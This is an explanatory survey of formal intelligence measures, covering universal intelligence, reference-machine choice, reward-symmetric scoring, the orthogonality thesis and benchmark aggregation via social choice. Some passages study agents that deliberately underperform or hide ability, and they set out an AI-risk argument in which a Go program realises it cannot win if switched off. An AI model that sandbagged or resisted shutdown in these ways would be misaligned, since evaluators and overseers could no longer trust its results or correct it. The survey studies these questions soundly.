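Legg and Veness tested this approach with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They generated random BF programs to use as environments and discarded those that ran too long. Shorter programs come up more often by chance, so this sampling automatically gives them more weight. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In tests of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order, from worst to best: random behavior, a program that only tracked the average reward of each action, three standard learning algorithms,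 and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

The results changed little when the researchers varied the number of symbols each BF memory cell could store, or the order in which programs output observations and rewards. The length of the test mattered more. MC-AIXI learns slowly, and it ranked lower when there were fewer rounds.

This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only a single machine and some minor variations on it. Legg and Veness described how other machines would shift the weights. Environments that are easy to describe using lists would count for more on a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, and environments with logical rules would count for more on one resembling Prolog. They also considered a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would bring the test closer to the real world but would be much harder to develop.

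Attempts to identify the most natural machine mathematically have not succeeded. Markus Müller imagined a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, favoring machines that are easy to simulate. If the process settled down, the machines it visited most would be the natural ones, but he proved that it never does. Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine.

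Short translators don't rule out much rigging either. In the example above, where the punishing environment has 100 times the weight of the original mixture, a program written for the original machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the rigged one. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the favored policy, but that description is very short because the policy is to do nothing.

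Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice of machine. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that, for predicting sequences, a weighted mixture of all universal machines is equivalent to a single universal machine. Different weights correspond to different single machines, so whoever picks the weights is in effect picking a machine.

People could also agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that people would converge on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their favorite language and translate them when necessary. This agreement would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the meter did for lengths. But unlike switching from meters to feet, switching machines can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

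### Symmetry

Another approach restricts the weights instead of the machine. Legg and Veness paired every environment with a copy whose rewards have the opposite sign, and gave both the same weight. An agent that acts at random then scores zero on average, a convenient baseline.

This condition also means that an agent can no longer look intelligent by doing nothing. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in an environment and in that environment's mirror image, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. Only an agent that responds to rewards can score above zero.

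But an evaluator can still rig the weights against a particular agent. Suppose an agent presses left after a first reward of +1 and right after a first reward of −1. The evaluator picks two environments. The first starts with a reward of +1, then gives −100 for left and +100 for right. The second starts with a reward of −1, then gives +100 for left and −100 for right. The agent presses the wrong button in both. If the evaluator gives this pair nearly all the weight, the agent does much worse than random behavior, and an agent with the opposite habit does much better.

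### The universe or human culture as the machine

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would be the volume of the smallest physical device that could produce it. Nobody would have to choose a programming language, since everyone lives in the same universe.

Özkural acknowledges that science doesn't yet have a complete description of how the universe works at the lowest level, and that a low-level description is a clumsy way to represent everyday problems. A game of chess, for example, is simple to people but very complicated as an arrangement of particles. He would deal with this by adding a memory bank of relevant knowledge, but then somebody has to decide what goes into it. He also lists six alternatives to volume, based on quantities such as the energy needed to run or build the device, and a message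 that is simple by one measure may not be simple by another.

According to Özkural, Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach to prediction, had also found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior knowledge. Solomonoff considered subjectivity desirable and necessary, since nobody can solve a hard problem without knowing something beforehand.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes the opposite approach, building human knowledge into the machine by using language models to measure complexity. A description takes fewer bits if it is more probable under the model, and the total includes a penalty for the computation needed to carry out the description. On this measure, the sequence "William I, William II, Henry I" is simple because "the kings and queens of England" is a familiar phrase. A program for a minimal machine with no knowledge of history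 would have to spell out the names.

Hernández-Orallo used a 14-billion-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of sequence puzzles, then gave the puzzles to twelve language models. The models did worse on puzzles with higher estimated difficulty, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This suggests that the scale captures something real about difficulty, at least for systems that learned from similar text. The puzzles only require continuing a sequence, so they don't test how well an agent acts. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid defining intelligence relative to any particular culture, whereas this scale depends on culture by design.

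### Dependence as a feature

If an evaluator has to choose a machine, they might as well choose one that favors the goals they care about. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can use Hibbard's construction to give chess half the weight. Someone interested in games generally can use a machine on which the rules of games are short. Each machine then defines a different kind of intelligence, so two evaluators who get different results may be measuring different things.

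Peter Sunehag and Hutter explored how to improve a reference machine for a purpose. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), they started with one machine and looked for others on which programs with high utility are short. The resulting machine better suits what its users care about, but the users have to supply the utilities. Leike and Hutter likewise concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

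This defense works well for an evaluator who says which machine they used and why, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the measure has no subjective criteria.

### Should simple environments count for more?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they might not agree that simplicity should determine the weights. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

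Good reasoning of this kind doesn't always succeed. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 bills and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying yes wins the money, so an intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth bill. But the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that bill. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want such cases to count for little, so that agents that apply Occam's razor do well on average. Their weights achieve this because an environment with a special rule for the thirteenth bill takes a longer program than one without it.

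The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject this reasoning in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that people differ greatly in what they mean by "simple", and that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, as when particles combine into galaxies and individuals into nations. Machine learning researchers do have reasons to prefer simple models, such as saving computation and predicting new data better, but these reasons don't require the truth to be simple.

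Part of the preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many computable environments, so their weights can add up to a finite total only if they shrink toward zero as complexity increases. But the weights don't have to halve with each added bit of program length, and the evaluator can weight any finite set of environments in any way. An evaluator who sets a maximum program length can even give complex environments more weight than simple ones.

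Hibbard saw an argument for doing so. Under Occam's razor, a short answer that fits the evidence is better than a long one. But the environments in an intelligence test are the questions, and longer programs tend to produce harder ones. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, a few lucky early choices in very simple environments could count for more than skill in very difficult ones. Legg and Hutter accept that complexity is different from difficulty. For example, a complex environment is easy if it always gives the maximum reward. They weight by complexity to reward agents for reasoning well about what kind of environment they are in.

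### Stating the weights openly

Other measures include the evaluator's priorities as a separate term. Legg and Hutter quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's informal definition of intelligence, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which already differs from theirs in what it emphasizes. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Goertzel adapted their formula into a measure he called pragmatic general intelligence. In simplified form, it is

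Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g),

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal there. Goertzel doesn't require the weights to come from program lengths. An evaluator can choose them to reflect the environments and goals that matter in practice.

Suppose two agents run a shop. Agent A scores 0.9 for profit and 0.3 for pleasing customers, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

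| Weight on profit | Weight on pleasing customers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The agents swap ranks, as they can when an evaluator switches reference machines. But here anyone can see why and argue about whether profit deserves a weight of 0.7. With universal intelligence, the same disagreement could be hidden in the design of a programming language.

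Goertzel also defined an "efficient" version that takes computing resources into account. Legg and Hutter had deliberately left resources out, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

François Chollet made efficiency central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His formula measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, it averages the following quantity over a chosen set of tasks:

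task value × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience).

A system gets more credit if the task differs more from what it has practiced, and less if it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or training. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed four times as much knowledge and experience in total gets a quarter of the credit. The task value is how much the evaluator cares about skill at that task, and the evaluator also chooses which tasks to include.

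Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of visual puzzles for testing AI systems that has since grown into a series of benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo notes that these benchmarks don't actually use the formula. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and used human performance to judge their difficulty. In practice, the designers set the weights when they decide which puzzles to include.

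## Agents that aim at something other than what is rewarded

Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test receives the lowest possible score, but probably knows all the answers. On a 20-question test, a person who guesses will get everything wrong only about once in a million attempts, which is also how often they will get everything right.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) uses an example from Plato's *Lesser Hippias* to ask whether an agent that reliably does the opposite of what an evaluator wants should count as intelligent. In the dialogue, Socrates argues that an ignorant person who wants to lie will often tell the truth by accident, while a wise person who wants to lie "would always consistently lie".

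### Agents that seek punishment

Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as the weighted total of its rewards over all computable environments. They originally allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter also allow negative rewards, or punishments, and keep the expected total reward in each environment between −1 and 1.

They pair every agent with a dual, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. Every environment also has a dual, the mirror image with opposite rewards that Legg and Veness used.

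Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons ten times. It starts with the left button, repeats any action that earns a reward, and switches after a punishment. In one environment, left gives 0.1 and right gives −0.1, so the agent presses left every time and earns 1. Its dual also starts with left, but treats the reward as a punishment and presses right the other nine times, so it earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in total. The dual environment swaps the rewards for the two buttons.

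| | Original environment | Dual environment |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dual agent | −0.8 | −1 |

The dual agent's total in the dual environment is always the negative of the original agent's total in the original environment:

V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ),

where the bars mark the duals of the agent π and the environment μ. The dual agent sees the same events with the signs of the rewards reversed, and reacts to them as the original agent reacts to the unreversed ones. The two agents therefore take the same actions with the same probabilities. In the example, both press left ten times, and one earns 1 while the other earns −1.

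Alexander and Hutter proved that the agents' overall scores are also opposites,

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π),

as long as the reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as its dual. The dual agent's score is the weighted sum of its totals in every environment. Each of those totals is the negative of what the original agent gets in that environment's dual. The dual has the same weight and appears exactly once in the sum, so everything adds up to the negative of the original agent's score. If the two environments in the table were the only ones and each had a weight of 1/2, the original agent would score 0.9 and its dual −0.9.

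Alexander and Hutter build a machine with this symmetry by starting from any reference machine and requiring every program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG. NEG reverses the sign of the rewards, so an environment and its dual have equally short programs.

The symmetry also gives a short proof that any agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Such an agent is its own dual, so its score must equal its negative.

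Alexander and Hutter defend negative intelligence scores by arguing that if the score measures how well an agent extracts rewards, an agent that extracts large punishments should score below zero. They also argue that it is natural for an agent and its dual to have opposite scores. Their example is an agent that flips a coin before entering each environment, then acts as the original agent on heads and as the dual on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no meaningful difference, so both versions should have the same score. They think it would be strange for an agent and its dual to share any score except zero, so the coin-flipping agent should score zero. This is possible only if the two agents it imitates have opposite scores.

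Leike and Hutter had already observed that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, because inverting the rewards turns one task into the other. They kept rewards between 0 and 1, so inverting a reward r means replacing it with 1 − r. AIXI gets the highest score, and its "twin sister", which minimizes expected reward, gets the lowest, which is slightly above 0 because some environments give rewards whatever an agent does. No computer can run either agent, but a program that memorizes enough of one agent's early actions can get as close as we like to that agent's score.

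### Performance or ability?

Alexander and Hutter describe the signed score and its absolute value as "two equally valid measures". The signed score measures performance, while its absolute value measures how consistently an agent pushes rewards in one direction, whether up or down. If each right answer on the true-false test earns 1/20 and each wrong answer loses 1/20, the person who gets everything wrong has a signed score of −1 and an absolute score of 1.

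An evaluator who needs correct answers should care about performance. But if they know the score is negative, they can reverse all the answers and get a perfect paper. Alexander and Hutter's advice for an agent with negative universal intelligence is to "just flip rewards", which makes the agent behave like its dual.

However, it can be impossible to determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward of 0.01, waits for the agent to submit a computer program, and gives a reward of −0.51 for the submission. It then runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever halts. The agent's total is 0.5 if the program halts and −0.5 if it runs forever. No general method can determine whether a program halts, so if this environment and its dual have nearly all the weight, no general method can determine the sign of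 an agent's score either. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

Taking the absolute value also does not help measure the intelligence of an agent whose goal is unrelated to the evaluator's. A test-taker who knows all the answers might use a true-false answer sheet to write a message in Morse code, with "true" for dots and "false" for dashes. The message has nothing to do with the questions, so about half the answers will be right, and the test-taker will score about zero on both measures, like someone who guesses.

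Deep Blue tries to win at chess whether or not anyone rewards it for winning. Because it ignores rewards, it too scores exactly zero on both measures on a symmetric machine, as does a program that always plays the first legal move. An agent that pursues an unrelated goal but uses rewards as clues about its surroundings might score slightly above or below zero.

### What an agent could do

A low score is good evidence that an agent didn't do what the evaluator wanted, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't have done so if it had shared the evaluator's goal.

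A score far below chance suggests hidden ability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether AI models can tell which proposal in a pair experienced researchers would prefer. Humans would choose the preferred proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. If a model scored 23 percent, reversing its choices would make it as useful as a human who scored 77. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a low score, because a model that guessed would get 36 or fewer pairs right (39 percent) only about 2 percent of the time.

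Even so, a score of 23 percent wouldn't prove that a model knew the researchers' preferences and defied them. It might favor longer proposals when the researchers favored shorter ones. A score of 50 percent would be even less informative, since it could come from inability or an unrelated goal.

Another kind of evidence is whether an agent's answers change when the correct answers do. If we replace each statement on a true-false test with its negation, a person who is deliberately getting everything wrong will change every answer. A person who always writes "true" won't change any, but neither will the Morse code writer, so unchanged answers don't show that a person lacks knowledge.

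The most direct test is to give the agent a reason to pursue the evaluator's goal. We could tell the Morse code writer that we will publish their message if they first get a perfect score. A perfect score would show that they had the ability all along, but a lower one could mean that they lack the knowledge or that they don't believe us.

An evaluator can change an AI system's instructions or train it on the new goal. If the system does well after very little training, it probably had most of the necessary skills already. If it does well only after a lot of training, it may have learned them during that training. An evaluator can also test the component skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues did for their block towers. This assumes that the agent tries harder on the separate tests than on the main task.

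### The orthogonality thesis

Many arguments about the dangers of AI rely heavily on the possibility that a very capable machine could want something quite different from what we want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of such goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

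Alexander and Hutter note that the absolute score fits this thesis better than the signed one. If an agent switched from seeking rewards to seeking punishments and kept all its skills, its signed score would change from positive to negative while its absolute score stayed the same. The fit is only partial, though, because both scores would drop to about zero if the agent switched to an unrelated goal.

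The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that arguments about AI risk tend to replace this claim with a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection. In their reconstruction, the standard argument starts from the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, adds the orthogonality thesis as a second premise, and concludes that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

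Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the second premise, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, which is the kind Legg and Hutter define. Müller and Cannon compare the first kind to a general and the second to a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

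Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence couldn't do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be such a threat. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. A program that considers only moves on a Go board would never think of such things. They ask why a machine that could think of such things couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

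However, a machine could consider that thought and reject it. If it judges everything by its usefulness for winning at Go, it will conclude that nothing matters more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that other intelligent agents could reflect and keep theirs.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. They reply that people who warn about AI risk should then state and defend this assumption. The other is to assume that a machine could see that its goal was wrong but lack the motivation to change it. They question whether moral insight without motivation is possible, and add that the argument would then no longer depend on the orthogonality thesis.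 They still think purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

Using the general sense of intelligence would make agents harder to score. If intelligence includes choosing good goals, an evaluator needs a ranking of goals as well as a ranking of outcomes, and people with different ethical views will rank goals differently.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

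An AI system that doesn't do what its developers want may be pursuing some other goal, or may not be pursuing any goal consistently. In a blog post on the "hot mess theory of AI misalignment", Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that smarter entities tend to be less consistent. He asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The entities the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second.

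Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, looked for this pattern in the errors of AI models. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on each task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and a target, such as the correct answer. Variance measures how much individual results differ from that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and close to 1 if its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

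In the software tasks, the target was code that passes every test. Suppose there are ten tests. Model X always fails the tenth and passes the others, while model Y fails each test at random in a tenth of its runs. A second evaluator would prefer code that fails the tenth test, because they don't want the feature it checks for.

| Model | Target | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
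| X | Pass all ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | Pass all ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| X | Pass nine, fail the tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 | No errors to split |
| Y | Pass nine, fail the tenth | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Changing the target changes the bias but not the variance. Model X goes from consistently wrong to perfect. The share of Model Y's error that comes from inconsistency falls from 90 percent to 50 percent, though the model behaves exactly as before. Without a target, the bias is undefined, so when Hägele and colleagues gave models open-ended questions about AI safety, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

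In the summer of 2025, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. This is partly because harder questions take more reasoning, but it was also true across attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

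Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this as a sign that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

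*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a different goal. The smaller models in the last experiment had more bias because they were worse at the task, with no sign that they were aiming at anything else. Even a rock is highly coherent by this measure. On a true-false test, someone who deliberately answers every question wrong and someone who always writes "true" both have an error-incoherence of 0, but only the first needs to know the answers.

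Consistent errors can also come from a skilled agent with the wrong goal. One commenter mentioned a program that learned to move right in a platform game instead of pursuing a coin. If the coin is always at the far right, both goals lead to the same behavior. When somebody moves the coin, the program runs past it as skillfully as before. This shows that it can run and jump, but it may never have learned to find a coin.

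Inconsistent errors also do not show that an agent has no goal. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player would look very incoherent to an evaluator who scored every move against the target of always playing rock.

The critique also questions whether a high share of inconsistent errors is reassuring, using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would be unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. He made an exception for a model that someone had directly trained to pursue a harmful goal.

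The paper covers this exception by splitting bias further into two parts: how far the model's average behavior is from its training objective, and how far that objective is from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believed the second part was negligible for their tasks. But they worry that if developers choose a training objective badly, this part will come to dominate as models improve and the other sources of error shrink. If a model pursued such an objective perfectly, it would make no errors measured against that objective, and any errors measured against the developers' intentions would be consistent.

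## Combining goals that disagree: votes, dominance and profiles

The three evaluators who scored agents P and Q earlier might want to agree on a single verdict. If they average their scores, P wins with 1.47 bits to Q's 0.70, but if they vote, Q wins two to one, because evaluators 2 and 3 both rank Q's outcome above P's. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the rule for combining them, which somebody also has to choose.

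The two rules disagree because evaluator 1 ranks P's outcome first and Q's last, a gap of 3 bits. The other two evaluators rank them next to each other, with gaps of 0.42 and 0.26 bits. An average gives the wide gap more influence, while a vote counts each preference once, whatever its size. It isn't obvious which is fairer, because evaluator 1 might hardly care which of the eight outcomes happens.

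### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking when there are three or more agents. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM, a benchmark suite that records speed and other metrics as well as accuracy. They treated each metric as a voter and compared three older language models on questions about formal logic:

| Place | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
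|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so a majority vote across the three measures produces a loop.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. If there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters (two or more), no rule can meet all of these conditions:

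- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a complete ranking without loops.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how each voter compares A with B, not on where they put other candidates.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, and averaging bits breaks the fourth if we treat the outcomes as the candidates. Suppose evaluator 1 moves P's outcome from first place to seventh, which is still above Q's. Every evaluator still ranks the two outcomes in the same order as before, but P's average falls to 0.54 bits and Q takes the lead.

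In machine intelligence, the candidates are usually agents, and the voters can be tasks, environments or people. A dictator would then be a single task or environment that settles the ranking regardless of how the agents do on the others, or a single person whose preferences override everyone else's. Under the fourth condition, releasing a new agent can't change which of two older agents ranks higher.

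Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that take just rankings as input. Universal intelligence adds up rewards, so it can avoid the theorem, but someone has to decide how much a reward in one environment is worth relative to a reward in another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes other inputs that researchers have studied since Arrow, such as grades or lists of the candidates each voter approves of. It also mentions a similar theorem for rules that only pick a winner, so giving up a full ranking doesn't remove the difficulty.

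### Benchmarks as elections

Several research groups have used social choice theory to design or criticize AI benchmarks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. The method needs only rankings or pairwise comparisons, so the scores on different tasks don't have to be in comparable units.

Combining rankings has the disadvantage that irrelevant models can affect the result, according to *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024). Gordienko and colleagues found an example in HELM's questions on world history. They ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama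 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down a place on time. Adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects, and majority voting could produce loops in 51.

Benchmarks that average scores have problems too. Zhang and Hardt examined seven such benchmarks and eleven that combine rankings. The more the ranking of models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more Zhang and Hardt could alter the overall ranking with changes that shouldn't matter. This is a problem for measuring general ability, because benchmarks for it include many tasks in order to test different things.

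Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think Arrow's first condition is too demanding for benchmarks. Metrics don't rank models in every possible way. Sometimes the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the farther they are from it in either direction. A loop can form among three models only if each of them ranks last of the three on some metric, as in the formal logic example. On such a line, the middle one of any three models never ranks last, so majority voting with an odd number of metrics always produces a coherent ranking.

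In 41 percent of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested, the models could be arranged like this in every subject. Majority voting can also work without this structure, and it gave a coherent ranking in 94 percent of individual cases, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. It essentially always worked with three accuracy metrics, and it worked 81 percent of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Voting is therefore most reliable when the metrics nearly agree, but the choice of rule also matters least in those cases.

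If the majority's preferences form a loop, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, an evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine learning data, 40 gave a coherent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. To choose from a shortlist, they recommend going by the application's priorities, such as accuracy, which an evaluator has to supply.

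*Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* looks for the ranking that makes the fewest mistakes in predicting how pairs of agents compare. It treats the votes as imperfect evidence about one true ranking, which makes sense if the voters are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes get it wrong. But the evaluators of P and Q disagree because they want different things, so averaging out errors wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

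Whoever designs a benchmark decides which metrics get a vote. If we added two more metrics that rank the three models by accuracy, the accuracy ranking would have three votes out of five, and the loop would disappear. This could easily happen in practice, since four of the six HELM metrics in Gordienko and colleagues' study are versions of accuracy. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose a small set of metrics that represents a larger one. One of its conditions can stop the smaller set from ignoring any large enough group of metrics that all place the same model near the top, but it still counts four versions of accuracy as four metrics.

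### Environments as voters

Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, used this difference to compare agents without a dictator. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends ignoring the size of the lead on the grounds that every environment has an equivalent one with all rewards multiplied by 10,000.

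He then needed to determine which sets of environments are enough to win. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the conditions that winning sets should satisfy:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- If a set of voters doesn't win, the set of all the other voters does.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

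A collection of sets that satisfies all four conditions is an ultrafilter. The last condition is strange, and ordinary majorities don't satisfy it. Among three voters, any two form a majority, but two different pairs share only one voter, who is not a majority. The condition prevents loops in the combined ranking. If one winning set ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, only the voters in both sets are certain to rank A above C, so those voters must also form a winning set.

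With a finite number of voters, these conditions always produce a dictator. Suppose no single voter can win alone. Then everyone except voter 1 is a winning set, and so is everyone except voter 2. The voters these sets have in common, everyone except 1 and 2, must also win. Continuing like this eventually excludes every voter, so the empty set wins, which contradicts the first condition. So some voter must be able to win alone, and that voter always decides the result.

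With infinitely many voters, this argument never reaches the empty set, because any finite number of steps leaves infinitely many voters. The economists Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that rules without a dictator are then possible. Each such rule corresponds to a free ultrafilter, meaning one in which no single voter can win alone.

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that it is impossible to give a concrete example of one. A free ultrafilter has to settle whether the even-numbered environments beat the odd-numbered ones, whether every third environment beats the rest, and so on for every possible set, without breaking the four conditions. Alexander accepts that his method is useless for calculations, but values it because he can prove theorems about it. He also suggests that it partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence can't be defined.

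The choice of ultrafilter can also reverse the result. Suppose agent A earns more than agent B in every even-numbered environment, and B earns more than A in every odd-numbered one. A is then more intelligent under free ultrafilters that contain the set of even-numbered environments, and B is more intelligent under the others. Alexander calls a list of environments together with an ultrafilter an "electorate", and accepts that two electorates can disagree, because they may measure different types of intelligence. For example, an evaluator interested in chess could list only environments that involve playing chess.

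Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can determine which of two agents ranks higher. If each environment appears on the list once, an agent could do better in the first billion and still rank lower because of the rest. Alexander objects that universal intelligence, by contrast, depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits, even though nearly all environments are more complex. But no test that anyone could carry out would settle a comparison under a free ultrafilter.

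Alexander also considers teams. Suppose the first observation reveals whether an environment's number is even or odd, and a team acts like A in the even-numbered environments and like B in the odd-numbered ones. The team always earns as much as the better of the two, and it earns more than A in every odd-numbered environment. Yet if the even-numbered environments decide the vote, the team only ties with A.

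### Doing at least as well on every goal

Most people would probably say that the team is more intelligent than A, since it never does worse and often does better. An evaluator could accept only comparisons like this one, and count one agent as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. In that case, it dominates the other agent.

Dominance requires no weights and can't produce loops, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, neither P nor Q dominates the other, because evaluator 1 prefers P's outcome and the others prefer Q's. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) explains that majority rule gives up transitivity, while a rule based on dominance gives up completeness.

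If the goals include everything in Legg and Hutter's theory, dominance never ranks one agent above another, because Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other over all computable environments. For example, AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, doesn't dominate a program that always presses the left button. If their rewards ever differ, AIXI must at some point press a different button. We can define an environment that leads both agents to the first such point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that presses left and nothing to one that doesn't, so the program does better there.

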